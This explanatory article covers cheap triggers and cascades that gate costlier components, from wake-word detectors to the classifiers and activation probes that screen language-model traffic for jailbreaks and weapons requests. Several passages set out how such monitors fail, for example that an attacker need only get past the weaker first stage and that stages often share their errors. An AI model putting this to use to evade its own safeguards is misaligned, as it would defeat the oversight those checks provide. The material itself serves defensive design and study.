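# Cheap triggers that decide when a risky AI component may run

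## What a trigger does and which errors matter

A trigger is a test that takes few resources to run and decides whether another component runs. The test can be a small classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes), a rule, or a sensor reading with a cut-off. The component it controls, called the gated component, is usually more capable, more invasive or needs more resources than the test. Examples include motion sensors that start cameras and the classifiers that since 2026 have moved some requests from a frontier language model (one of the most capable available) to a weaker one.

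The smart speaker is the most familiar example. An Amazon Echo's microphone is on all day, but according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the device doesn't store audio or send it to Amazon's servers until it detects its wake word (usually "Alexa") or someone presses a button. It checks for the wake word in a short buffer in its working memory, which new sound continuously overwrites (Amazon, 2023).

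Apple has described its "Hey Siri" detector in more detail. A small neural network takes about 0.2 seconds of audio at a time and estimates which of about twenty speech sounds it contains. A second step adds up those estimates in the order the sounds occur in the phrase to produce a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the trigger fires and the gated component starts. On an Echo, that component is the audio stream to the cloud and the speech recognition there. Otherwise, new audio replaces the old and none of it leaves the device.

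That default has exceptions. The Echo's stream includes a fraction of a second of audio from before the wake word, and a setting called Follow Up Mode lets people keep talking to the device without repeating the wake word.

### Three roles

A wake word is a permitting trigger: the gated component stays off until the trigger fires.

A restricting trigger has the opposite default, so the gated component runs unless the trigger fires. When Anthropic launched its language model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. If a classifier fires, the request goes to a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch), which is called a fallback. Anthropic has since put narrower restrictions of the same kind on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

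When an escalating trigger fires, it starts a slower, more accurate check before the system decides what to do. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The trigger is a probe, a very small classifier that takes little compute. It reads a language model's internal activations while the model runs and scores every exchange. When the score passes a threshold, a separate, far larger classifier also examines the exchange, and a weighted combination of the two scores determines whether the system refuses.

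Real products combine these roles. On an iPhone, a small detector on a low-power chip wakes the main processor, which runs a larger network over the same sound before Siri responds, so the permitting trigger contains an escalating one. An Apple Watch runs its "Hey Siri" detector only after a motion sensor registers a raised wrist.

### The dangerous error changes sides

Every trigger can fire when it should not, which is a false positive, or fail to fire when it should, which is a miss. Which error causes harm depends on the trigger's role.

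A smart speaker that misses its wake word makes the user repeat it, but one that triggers by mistake can send part of someone's conversation to a company. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues played television shows, newscasts and other recordings to eleven speakers and found more than 1,000 sound sequences that wrongly triggered one. For example, "election", pronounced a certain way, can be mistaken for "Alexa". The cloud checks the wake word again with more computing power and ends the stream if it doesn't detect the word, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, but some audio has already been sent by then.

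For the trigger in front of Fable 5, the order is reversed and a miss is the worse error. A false positive sends a student's harmless question about cells to a weaker model, which is a nuisance, while a miss can let the stronger model help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives this as the reason the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, although it knew that legitimate users would find this frustrating. As a safety margin, the designers deliberately let the trigger fire on some queries that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would pass.

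With an escalating trigger, a miss is final because no later check sees the case, while a false positive only adds computation. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system for a month alongside live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole marked 0.05% for refusal, so roughly 99 in 100 escalations resulted only in extra computation. For the other 94.5% of traffic, the system relied on the probe's score alone.

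*Uncertainty-triggered wake-up enables energy-efficient, error-resilient edge AI with memristor front ends* (Ballet, Romdhane and colleagues, 2026) describes a heartbeat monitor designed around this asymmetry. A very low-power chip screens each beat and wakes a processor with a better classifier if the beat looks abnormal. Confusing one abnormal type with another does little harm, since either wakes the processor. The dangerous error is classifying an abnormal beat as normal, so the chip also wakes the processor when "normal" ties with an abnormal class or when the output is invalid. In the test, 99.8% of abnormal beats and 1.88% of normal beats caused a wake-up. The extra rule contributed 1.5 percentage points of the 99.8%. The researchers drew training and test beats at random from the same pool of recordings, so the figures are good for comparing designs but a poor guide to performance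 on new patients.

The errors also differ in who notices them. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued in 1975 that systems should base access on permission rather than exclusion (reprinted in Levchenko 2017, *Principles*). A mistake in a permission scheme tends to shut somebody out, which soon comes to light, while a mistake in an exclusion scheme tends to let somebody in and may go unnoticed. The argument fits restricting triggers well, because Anthropic tells users when a fallback happens, so they can complain, whereas a person who has slipped past the classifier has good reason to keep quiet.

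It fits permitting triggers less well. An access list with a missing entry can only refuse, but a wake-word detector relies on scores, so it can wrongly accept sound as well as wrongly reject it. Users notice when the detector misses the wake word, but Apple points out that its system does not capture these failed attempts, so its engineers lack the examples they would most like to learn from.

Keeping a component off is not always safe. When people depend on it, a permitting trigger that misses can be dangerous. Massacci argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that Saltzer and Schroeder had access to information in mind when they proposed denying access by default, and that the rule can fail where software controls physical things. In one of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the pilots tried to override anti-stall software that was acting on faulty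 sensor data, but the software kept control. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, an attack cut heating controllers off from the internet, and they rebooted repeatedly until the heating shut down.

### Counting the errors

A small table of invented counts can define the four quantities that describe how often a trigger errs. Suppose a restricting trigger screens 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful.

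| | Harmful (should fire) | Harmless (should not fire) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Trigger stays silent | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Suppose a trigger checks 100,000 cases and should fire on 100 of them. The base rate is the share of all cases that should fire the trigger, here 0.1%. Recall is the share of those 100 cases on which it does fire. If it fires on 90, recall is 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of the other 99,900 cases on which it fires by mistake. If it fires on 999, that rate is 1%. Precision is the share of all firings that are correct, here 90 of 1,089, or about 8%.

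That last figure surprises most people, given that the trigger catches nine harmful requests in ten and errs on only one harmless request in a hundred. The reason is that harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about a thousand to one, so that 1% of the harmless pile is much bigger than 90% of the harmful one. With base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f,

precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f).

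When the cases a trigger looks for are very rare, its precision depends mostly on its false-positive rate. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* illustrates this with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then applies the same calculation to a computer network that logs a million records a day, twenty of them traces of a break-in. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If its recall fell to 70% at the same false-positive rate, about 58% of its alarms would still be real.

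Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is close to useless here. The trigger in the table is right 99% of the time, but one that never fired would be right 99.9% of the time. Ballet and colleagues avoided overall accuracy as their main measure because normal heartbeats would dominate in use and hide the missed abnormal ones.

Whether 8% precision is bad depends on what happens when the trigger fires. With a restricting trigger, it means that 999 people got a weaker answer so that 90 harmful requests could not reach the stronger model. With an escalating trigger, the same counts would mean that a resource-intensive check ran 1,089 times instead of 100,000, but that ten harmful requests went unchecked. How the errors of the two stages combine needs a separate calculation.

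### Moving the threshold

A trigger's recall and false-positive rate both change with its threshold. Lowering the threshold of the trigger in the table might let it catch 98 harmful requests instead of 90, but it might also fire on 5,000 harmless ones. Raising the threshold might reduce the false positives to 100 but let 40 harmful requests through. Google, in its teaching material for developers, advises prioritising recall where misses are worse and a low false-positive rate where false alarms are worse. Of the three roles, a wake word therefore needs a fairly high threshold, and a classifier in front of a dangerous capability needs a low one. The first stage of an escalating pair can also have a low threshold, because the second stage checks its false positives. Apple describes its newer voice trigger as a high-recall detector followed by a high-precision checker.

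Moving the threshold cannot reduce both errors at once. Each detector has a curve of possible pairs of error rates, and the threshold determines which point on the curve applies. Apple plotted this curve for a small and a larger network, and the larger one did better. Reducing both errors requires a better test or more information. Apple got a little more information from timing. If a score falls just short of the threshold, the detector becomes more sensitive for a few seconds, on the theory that someone the phone ignored will repeat the phrase.

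Cases are hard to count for a trigger that listens continuously, because background noise has no natural divisions. Apple therefore measures false activations per hour and misses as a share of attempts. To estimate false-alarm rates as low as one a week, it needs thousands of hours of recordings without the trigger phrase.

Manufacturers can let users adjust the threshold. Google, for example, lets owners of its speakers change how readily the device responds to "Hey Google". Anthropic instead began with a wide safety margin for everyone who used Fable 5.

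### Why use a cheap test, and what makes it hard

Triggers are often used to save energy. *LiteEMG-FM* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) describes a system that recognises gestures from the electrical activity of muscles, for uses such as controlling a prosthesis. People make the relevant gestures for a few minutes a day, but the sensor has to monitor for them all day, and running a large model continuously would use too much power for a wearable device. So a tiny network runs all the time to distinguish gestures from rest and irrelevant movement, and it starts the larger model when it detects a gesture. Delay also matters, because a prosthesis has to respond within about 200 milliseconds.

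In a data centre, the reason to use a cheap trigger is to save money. Anthropic reports that its first generation of jailbreak classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of computation, because large models had to process everything. The later design, which runs a probe first, adds about 1%.

Privacy is another reason to use a small test, because a program that fits on the device can examine sound without sending it anywhere. According to Google's *Your data stays private while Assistant's activation technologies improve*, even recordings that almost activated the assistant are not sent to Google's servers, though the device may keep them.

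Fable 5's trigger is meant to withhold a capability from certain requests. The test still has to use little compute, because it runs on all traffic to catch a small part of it. Anthropic's alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months until it had better safeguards.

All of these savings depend on the simpler part recognising the situations the stronger part was built for, or those in which its makers do not want it to run, and it may not always be able to. This is manageable for a wake word, because spotting one fixed phrase is far easier than understanding whatever sentence follows. The heartbeat screener needs only four measurements per beat, compared with 32 for the main classifier, because it only has to separate plainly normal beats from everything else.

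In biology, legitimate work is much harder to tell from preparation for an attack. Making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen that the vaccine is meant to stop, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. To make the distinction, a classifier may need much of the expertise that made the large model worth restricting, and it has to apply that expertise to people who disguise their purpose. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball and Gluch, 2025) also proves that for some language models, no efficient prompt filter can tell certain harmful prompts from benign ones. At launch, Anthropic avoided most of the problem by having its classifier decide something easier, roughly whether a request was about biology at all, so ordinary biology questions triggered fallbacks too.

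## How a cheap stage and a costly stage combine

An escalating trigger and the slower check it starts form a cascade, a sequence of tests in which each later test uses more resources and receives only the cases the earlier one passed on. Designers can calculate how the pair will perform if they know the error rates and resource use of both stages and have measured the second stage on the cases the first passes to it.

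### Recall, false positives and cost

Let r1 be the trigger's recall and f1 its false-positive rate. Let r2 and f2 be the same two rates for the second stage, counted only over the cases that the trigger escalates. Assume that the system acts on a case, for example by refusing a request, only if both stages fire. (Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers combine weighted scores instead, so this is a simplified version of that design.)

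The trigger escalates a share r1 of the harmful cases, and the second stage fires on a share r2 of those. Therefore

overall recall = r1 × r2.

The same reasoning for harmless cases gives

overall false-positive rate = f1 × f2.

Every case incurs the trigger's cost, c1, and an escalated case also incurs the second stage's cost, c2. If b is the base rate and q the share of all cases that the trigger escalates, then

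q = b·r1 + (1 − b)·f1

expected cost per case = c1 + q·c2.

Since r2 cannot be larger than 1, overall recall can never exceed r1, however good the second stage is.

In this example, 100 of a million exchanges with a language model are harmful. The trigger has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and the second stage has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Each run of the trigger uses 1 unit of compute, and each run of the second stage uses 100.

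| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Trigger fires | 95 | 49,995 | 50,090 |
| Second stage also fires | 85.5 | 500 | 585.5 |

Precision is 14.6% (85.5 out of 585.5), compared with 0.19% if the trigger's result were final. The two stages together use an average of about 6 units of compute per exchange, compared with 100 for running the second stage on everything. The second stage uses five of those six units, although it runs on only one exchange in twenty.

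Of the 14.5 harmful exchanges that get through, the trigger misses 5 and the second stage misses 9.5. Even a perfect second stage would catch only 95, because the trigger would still miss 5. An attacker therefore only needs to get past the trigger, which is the weaker of the two tests.

*Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (2026) reports results for a system that applied three classifiers in sequence to 1,321 examples. The system got all three labels right 71.7% of the time. The first classifier caused 19.6% of the errors. The later classifiers could not correct these, so even if they had been perfect, about one example in eighteen would still have been wrong.

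### Changing the base rate and the trigger

In the next table, r1, r2, f2 and both costs stay the same. The number of harmful exchanges in the million changes first, then the trigger's false-positive rate.

| Harmful exchanges | f1 | Escalated | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Precision | Cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 50,009 | 8.55 | 500 | 1.7% | 6.0 |
| 100 | 5% | 50,090 | 85.5 | 500 | 14.6% | 6.0 |
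| 1,000 | 5% | 50,900 | 855 | 500 | 63.1% | 6.1 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 59,000 | 8,550 | 495 | 94.5% | 6.9 |
| 100 | 1% | 10,094 | 85.5 | 100 | 46.1% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 20% | 200,075 | 85.5 | 2,000 | 4.1% | 21.0 |
| 100 | 50% | 500,045 | 85.5 | 5,000 | 1.7% | 51.0 |

The base rate hardly affects how much compute the cascade uses, because nearly all escalated exchanges are false positives whether the million contains 10 harmful exchanges or 1,000. But it greatly affects precision. When the cascade flags an exchange, it is wrong about 98% of the time at the lowest base rate and about 5% of the time at the highest. A company that tests its system on a set in which one exchange in a hundred is harmful will find that about 5% of flags are wrong, but in use the share may be much closer to 98%.

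The trigger's false-positive rate affects both cost and precision. The last three rows describe different triggers, since one trigger cannot change f1 while keeping r1 fixed. If lowering the original trigger's threshold raises r1 from 95% to 99% and f1 from 5% to 20%, the cascade catches 89.1 harmful exchanges, 3.6 more than before, but the cost per exchange rises from 6 units to 21. The cascade would also flag more harmless exchanges, though probably fewer than 2,000, because the additional exchanges have lower scores and the second stage should clear many of them easily.

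A quicker way to calculate the precision is to use odds. The odds that a random exchange is harmful are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. Each stage that fires multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is its recall divided by its false-positive rate. The trigger's ratio is 19 and the second stage's is 90, so together they multiply the odds by 1,710, to about 1 to 5.8, which is a precision of 14.6%. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of language-model tools for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), uses the same formula for a pair of automated judges.

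### The face detector that made cascades popular

The best-known early cascade is the face detector in Viola and Jones (2001), *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*. A face detector has to examine small windows of many sizes across the whole image, and almost none of them contain a face. Their test set of 130 images produced about 75 million windows and contained 507 faces. Henry Rowley and colleagues had already built a detector that used a fast neural network to select regions for a slower one, and Viola and Jones extended the idea to 38 stages.

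The first stage can be very simple. Viola and Jones built the first stage of their face detector from two features, each of which compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles (the eyes, for example, are usually darker than the cheeks). They lowered its threshold until it passed every face in a validation set, which meant it also passed 40% of the windows without a face. This stage took about 60 processor instructions per window and removed more than half of the work. The full detector contained 6,061 features but evaluated an average of only ten per window. It could process 15 small images a second on an ordinary computer of the time, about 15 times as many as Rowley's detector. It found 91.4% of the faces in the test set at a setting that produced 50 false detections across the whole set.

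The longer journal version, *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004), explains how error rates multiply over many stages. If each of ten stages detects 99% of the faces that reach it and wrongly passes 30% of the windows without faces, the cascade detects 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of all faces, and its false-positive rate is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Ten stages that would each be useless alone can therefore make a good detector, though losing 1% of faces at each stage adds up to a loss of almost 10%.

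These are rates for the windows that reach each stage, and the windows get harder to classify because every non-face that reaches the fifth stage, for example, has already passed four classifiers. Viola and Jones point out that later stages therefore have higher false-positive rates at the same recall. They trained each stage on the mistakes of the stages before it, so the later classifiers were trained on the kind of cases they would receive in use. Similarly, if the designers in the million-exchange example measure the second stage's 1% false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, the rate on escalated traffic will probably be higher.

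In a third paper, *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, Viola and Jones argued that the usual training method was wrong for a first stage because it minimises total errors. A first stage has to avoid misses but can produce many false positives. They changed the method to penalise misses more heavily throughout training. At a detection rate of 91%, their cascade produced about half as many false positives as one trained the usual way.

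The cascade's main advantage was speed. In the 2004 paper, Viola and Jones compared a cascade of ten 20-feature stages with a single 200-feature classifier. The two were about equally accurate, but the cascade was nearly ten times faster.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

The formulas for recall and false positives are always correct if designers measure r2 and f2 on escalated cases. If they instead test each stage separately on ordinary traffic and multiply the results, the answer is valid only if the two stages err independently.

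Suppose the second stage in the example wrongly flags 1% of harmless traffic in general, but also wrongly flags one in ten of the trigger's false positives for the same reason the trigger did. These might all be chemistry homework that mentions explosives. The second stage's false-positive rate on escalated traffic is then 10.9% (the shared 10%, plus 1% of the remaining 90%). The cascade flags about 5,450 harmless exchanges instead of 500, and precision falls from 14.6% to 1.5%. At worst, the trigger escalates all of the roughly 10,000 harmless exchanges that the second stage would wrongly flag, so the cascade flags them all and precision is 0.8%. A less accurate second stage, with a false-positive rate of 5% like the trigger's, could make exactly the same false positives as the trigger. It would remove none of them and, with its recall still at 90%, would miss 9.5 of the harmful exchanges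 the trigger caught, so the system would be better off without it.

If the two stages tend to miss the same harmful exchanges, a cascade catches more than it would if their errors were independent. Suppose the second stage alone would catch 90 of 100 harmful exchanges, and the five that the trigger misses are among the ten that the second stage would miss. The cascade then catches 90, compared with 85.5 if the errors were independent. The trigger doesn't reduce recall here, because the second stage would have missed those five anyway. Shared misses have the opposite effect in a system that runs both stages on every exchange and refuses when either one fires. That system would let through five of the 100 harmful exchanges, as many as the trigger alone, compared with 0.5 if the errors were independent.

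Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. The last result is a problem for designers, who would naturally choose an accurate model for the second stage. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Viola and Jones had a milder version of this problem in 2001, when a vote among three similar face detectors gave only a modest improvement, which they attributed to correlated errors.

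Shared errors also limit a cascade whose first stage gives final answers to the cases it keeps, because it can be more accurate than its second stage only through cases that the small model gets right and the large one gets wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested this with small models that judge written work. One of them supplied at most 14 such cases in the best cascade for each data set with graded scores. The large judge was especially likely to repeat the small one's mistakes where the small one was most confident, and a cascade keeps those confident verdicts. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) found that most of the cascades in one comparison were no more accurate than the better of their two stages. One escalated 95% of the items and scored 72.4%, against 72.5% for the larger model alone.

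A cascade can still be useful for saving money, since matching the larger model at a fraction of the cost is a good result. But the second stage should differ from the first in a way that affects its errors. *Agentic Security* recommends a model from another provider, a different kind of evidence, or a rule that checks something the first model cannot fake. Giving the same model a new prompt is likely to reproduce many of its mistakes.

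### Which cases to escalate

The cascade in the example has a single threshold. It clears every exchange that scores below it and escalates every exchange that scores above it. Many systems add an upper threshold, above which they act on the trigger's score alone, so only exchanges that score between the two thresholds go to the second stage.

Liskowski (2026), in *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL*, uses such a band for database queries that ask a language model a question about every row, such as whether a customer review is favourable. A small model scores each row. The system rejects rows below the lower threshold, accepts rows above the upper one and asks a large model about the rest. Lowering the lower threshold improves recall, and raising the upper one improves precision, but both widen the band and increase the cost. In one of Liskowski's methods, the user sets a single weight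 to balance errors against cost, and the system finds the two thresholds. This method reached a high standard of accuracy with up to 58% fewer calls to the large model than an earlier cascade. Liskowski treats the large model's answers as correct by definition when measuring accuracy, which suits databases but would hide the second stage's errors in a safeguard.

When the target cases are rare, the upper threshold avoids very few runs of the second stage. Suppose 30 harmful and 100 harmless exchanges in the million score so high that the system refuses them at once. The second stage then runs 130 fewer times out of 50,090. If its error rates on the rest stay the same, the cascade catches 88.5 harmful exchanges instead of 85.5 and flags 599 harmless ones instead of 500. The upper threshold therefore raises recall slightly but lowers precision, and the lower threshold still accounts for nearly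 all of the avoided runs.

Where should the thresholds be? Research on cascades calls escalation "deferral", and Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best possible rule for two models. For an input x, the system should escalate if

P(second model is right on x) − P(first model is right on x) > c,

where c is the cost of running the second model, expressed in errors. A cost of 0.1 means that the designer would pay for ten runs to prevent one error. If the first model has a 60% chance of being right and the second 95%, the expected gain is 0.35 and escalation is worthwhile. If the chances are 50% and 55%, it is not, even though the first model is less sure of its answer than before.

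In practice, there is no way to estimate the second model's chance of being right without running it, which would defeat the purpose. Most cascades therefore run the second model whenever the first model's confidence is low. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that this rule is as good as deciding by expected gain if the second model is equally reliable on all inputs, because the expected gain then depends only on the first model. More generally, the rule works whenever lower confidence in the first model corresponds to higher expected gain across inputs.

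They also found three situations in which a rule based on the first model's confidence works badly. In one experiment, the second model was trained on all the dog pictures in a large collection but only a few per cent of the others. The rule sent it difficult pictures of all kinds, including many on which it was likely to do worse than the first model. In another experiment, some of the labels were random, so the first model had low confidence, as it should, but the second could do no better. In the third situation, the mix of inputs changed between training and use, which made the first model's confidence misleading. A small extra network, trained to predict from the first model's output whether the second would do better, improved the results in all three situations. It did not help much where the second model was good at everything, and in one test it overfitted its training examples and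 did poorly on new ones.

Later studies confirm that a cascade depends on how informative the first model's confidence is. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades that score students' work. One built from two Claude models cost 76% less than using the large model every time, with no statistically clear loss of agreement with human scorers. A cascade of Gemini models did lose agreement, because the smaller model's stated confidence was a poor indicator of whether it was right. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) set a threshold on clean images and then tested the cascade on corrupted ones. In one setting, poor escalation lost about 19 percentage points of accuracy that the large model could have recovered. On a harder set of images, the large model also failed when noise was added, so no escalation rule could have helped.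 Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that, past a certain point, sending more cases from a probe to a language model increased the error rate.

The rule by Jitkrittum and colleagues weights all errors equally, although they note that it extends easily to unequal weights. A safeguard needs that extension. In the million-exchange example, an average escalated exchange has only a 0.19% chance of being harmful, so a system that weighted all errors equally would clear it. Escalating it makes sense only because a miss is so much worse than a false positive.

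The second stage runs about 586 times for each harmful exchange it catches, so it is justified only if stopping one is worth at least that many runs. Running it on the other 949,910 exchanges would catch 4.5 more harmful ones at the same recall, at about 211,000 runs each. Whether catching them is worth the money depends on what the exchanges could lead to, so the answer may differ between a request for an insult and a request for help with a pathogen.

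### A trigger too weak to use

Some triggers are too inaccurate for any threshold to work well. *WebOverlay* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system at Google that detects cookie notices, pop-up dialogs and other overlays in screenshots of web pages. Its main model costs $63 per million pages. To reduce this cost further, the researchers put a smaller image detector in front of the model and tested the pair on 2,364 pages, 420 of which had an overlay.

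| Trigger's threshold | Share of all pages that the trigger discards | Share of all overlays that the trigger discards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.1% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 11.4% | 5.0% |
| 0.25 | 25.3% | 13.6% |
| 0.30 | 37.4% | 21.0% |
| 0.40 | 53.3% | 31.0% |
| 0.50 | 63.6% | 39.8% |

When the trigger cut the main model's traffic roughly in half, 31% of the overlays never reached the main model. To keep 95% of the overlays, the trigger had to forward almost nine in ten pages. A second candidate for the trigger did even worse. Its scores were all so close to 0.5 that every threshold either forwarded most of the pages or discarded many of the overlays.

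The trigger's false-positive rate is not in the table, but it can be calculated using the formula for q. At a threshold of 0.40, it is about 42%, close to the 40% of Viola and Jones's two-feature classifier. But their classifier passed all the faces in its validation set at that rate, while the trigger passed only 69% of the overlays. A first stage can have a high false-positive rate if its recall is near 100%.

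The cascade would also save little in absolute terms, at most $34 per million pages at the 0.40 threshold. In those million pages, the trigger would discard about 55,000 overlays if they were as common as in the test set. Huang and colleagues concluded that a cascade is worth using only if its first stage costs almost nothing and ranks cases well. They recommend running the main model on every page and using the cascade only when the system is overloaded.

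A weak first stage can still be useful if designers restrict what it may decide. In *HydroJEV*, Mu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a cascade that sorts alarms in simulated water networks into cyberattacks, physical faults, normal changes and faulty sensors. The first stage is a fast general-purpose model with modest accuracy. Dismissing a real attack is the most serious error, so this model may settle a case only if it classifies the cause as a normal change or a faulty sensor and a separate set of hand-written rules gives the same answer. All other cases go to a large language model. On new test sets, the first stage settled 35% to 38% of cases, with no loss on a measure that weights all four causes equally. Attacks concealed by falsified readings still needed the large model's review.

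## Triggers that read a language model's text or activations

Designers have tried screening a language model's conversations with rules, topic classifiers, probes and small language models, listed here roughly from least to most compute.

### Four kinds of trigger

A rule can be as simple as a list of words, any of which fires the trigger. Looking up words takes almost no compute, but the same words often appear in both harmful and harmless requests. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, tested classifiers on pairs of requests that differ in only a few words. In one pair, the harmful request asks which printer produces passable twenty-pound notes at home, and the harmless one asks the same about stage money. A list that includes "printer" would fire on both. Wu and Wei also found that in many public safety datasets the words alone reveal which examples are harmful, so a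 word list can do much better on those datasets than in use.

A topic classifier decides what a text is about. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI runs one as the first stage of its biology safeguards and applies a second classifier, which needs more compute, only if the text concerns biology. Anyone who wants help with a pathogen has to discuss biology in some form, so such a trigger can have high recall. How much text it escalates depends on the users. On a service used mostly by biology students, it would send most of the traffic to the second stage.

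A probe does a short calculation on numbers that the guarded model has already computed. Only someone who runs the model can use a probe, because outsiders can't access those numbers. A probe can take less compute than a topic classifier if the classifier is itself a language model.

A small language model used as a trigger reads the text from scratch. Developers either train it further as a classifier or give it written instructions. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), the cost of running the model depends mainly on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it reads and writes. A monitor that reads each message once is fairly cheap, but one that rereads the whole conversation after every message is not. In a conversation of 20 equally long messages, the first monitor reads 20 messages in total and the second reads 210.

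Using a smaller model reduces the price per token, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. The benchmark measures accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In one of its tests, monitors kept an AUROC of at least 0.90 at model sizes down to 2 billion parameters. In another, on instructions planted in material the model reads, one monitor's AUROC fell from 0.98 with a 27-billion-parameter model to 0.81 with the 2-billion-parameter one.

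### A linear probe, step by step

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Cunningham and colleagues use the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, which makes 188,416 activations per token.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight that it learned in training, then adds up the products and a constant:

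z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The result z, called the logit, can be any number. The sigmoid function turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of −4 gives 0.02.

A single token is weak evidence about a conversation, so the probe keeps a running average of its scores. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Anthropic paper, averaged the newest score with the previous running average. Suppose the running average starts at 0 and four tokens in a row score 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. The average goes to 0.05, 0.08, 0.49 and 0.29, so a trigger with a threshold of 0.6 does not fire. If the fourth token also scores 0.9, the average reaches 0.69 and the trigger fires.

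Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, so the probe in the example needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many. The comparison excludes computing the activations, because the guarded model must do that anyway to write its answer.

In tests on prompts about biological weapons, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that their running-average probe did better than a separate classifier that used 2% of the guarded model's compute, but worse than one that used 9%. They also retrained only the last layer of the guarded model as a classifier. This took more compute than a probe but performed about as well as a separate classifier that added 25% to the guarded model's compute.

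### Training on labels for whole conversations

Labelers usually mark a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, but a probe that monitors a reply as the model writes it has to give a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless chemistry question and only one becomes dangerous. If training counts every token equally, the shared opening is labeled harmful in one example and harmless in the other, so the probe learns to score it 0.5.

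Cunningham and colleagues solved this by changing the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Their softmax-weighted loss weights each token in proportion to eᶻ, where z is the token's current logit, so a token with a logit of −4 counts about 1/1,100 as much as one with a logit of 3. In a harmful exchange, the harmless opening therefore has little effect on training, and the probe can keep giving it a low score. In a harmless exchange, the tokens with the highest logits are the false alarms, and training corrects those most strongly. This suits a trigger that can stop a reply at any point, because a single false alarm would stop a harmless reply.

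Without their second change, logit smoothing, one token with an unusually high logit could cause the probe to flag an entire exchange as harmful. During training, the probe averages the logits of 16 consecutive tokens before applying the sigmoid. Much longer windows made the probe worse. In use, the probe keeps a running average instead, which requires storing only one number.

The researchers tested both changes on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who try to break a system so that its makers can fix it. Each change reduced the share of attacks that the probe missed, and using both worked best. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks when it read all layers, and more when it read fewer.

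A team at Ant Group has since reproduced the training method on a different model. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) compares several losses using the same data and probe design. With equal weights, a token from the harmful part of a reply scored higher than a token from a harmless part 92.3% of the time, compared with 94.8% with Anthropic's weighting. The team also noted that the logits are nearly random early in training, so some tokens get large weights by chance. Its own loss starts with equal weights and changes them only once the scores have spread out. This loss did practically the same as Anthropic's weighting on that measure (94.81% compared with 94.78%) but was somewhat better at classifying whole replies.

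Other developers create labels for individual tokens. Qwen3Guard-Stream is a small language model that scores every token. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), its developers created its labels by having a model continue each unsafe reply from many different points, then looked for the earliest point from which the continuations were unsafe. This requires generating and judging many continuations. HaloGuard's developers instead wrote training replies in which they already knew where the harmful part began. In the Ant Group comparison, Qwen3Guard-Stream still ranked tokens worse than every probe, including the one trained with equal weights.

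### Constitutional Classifiers++

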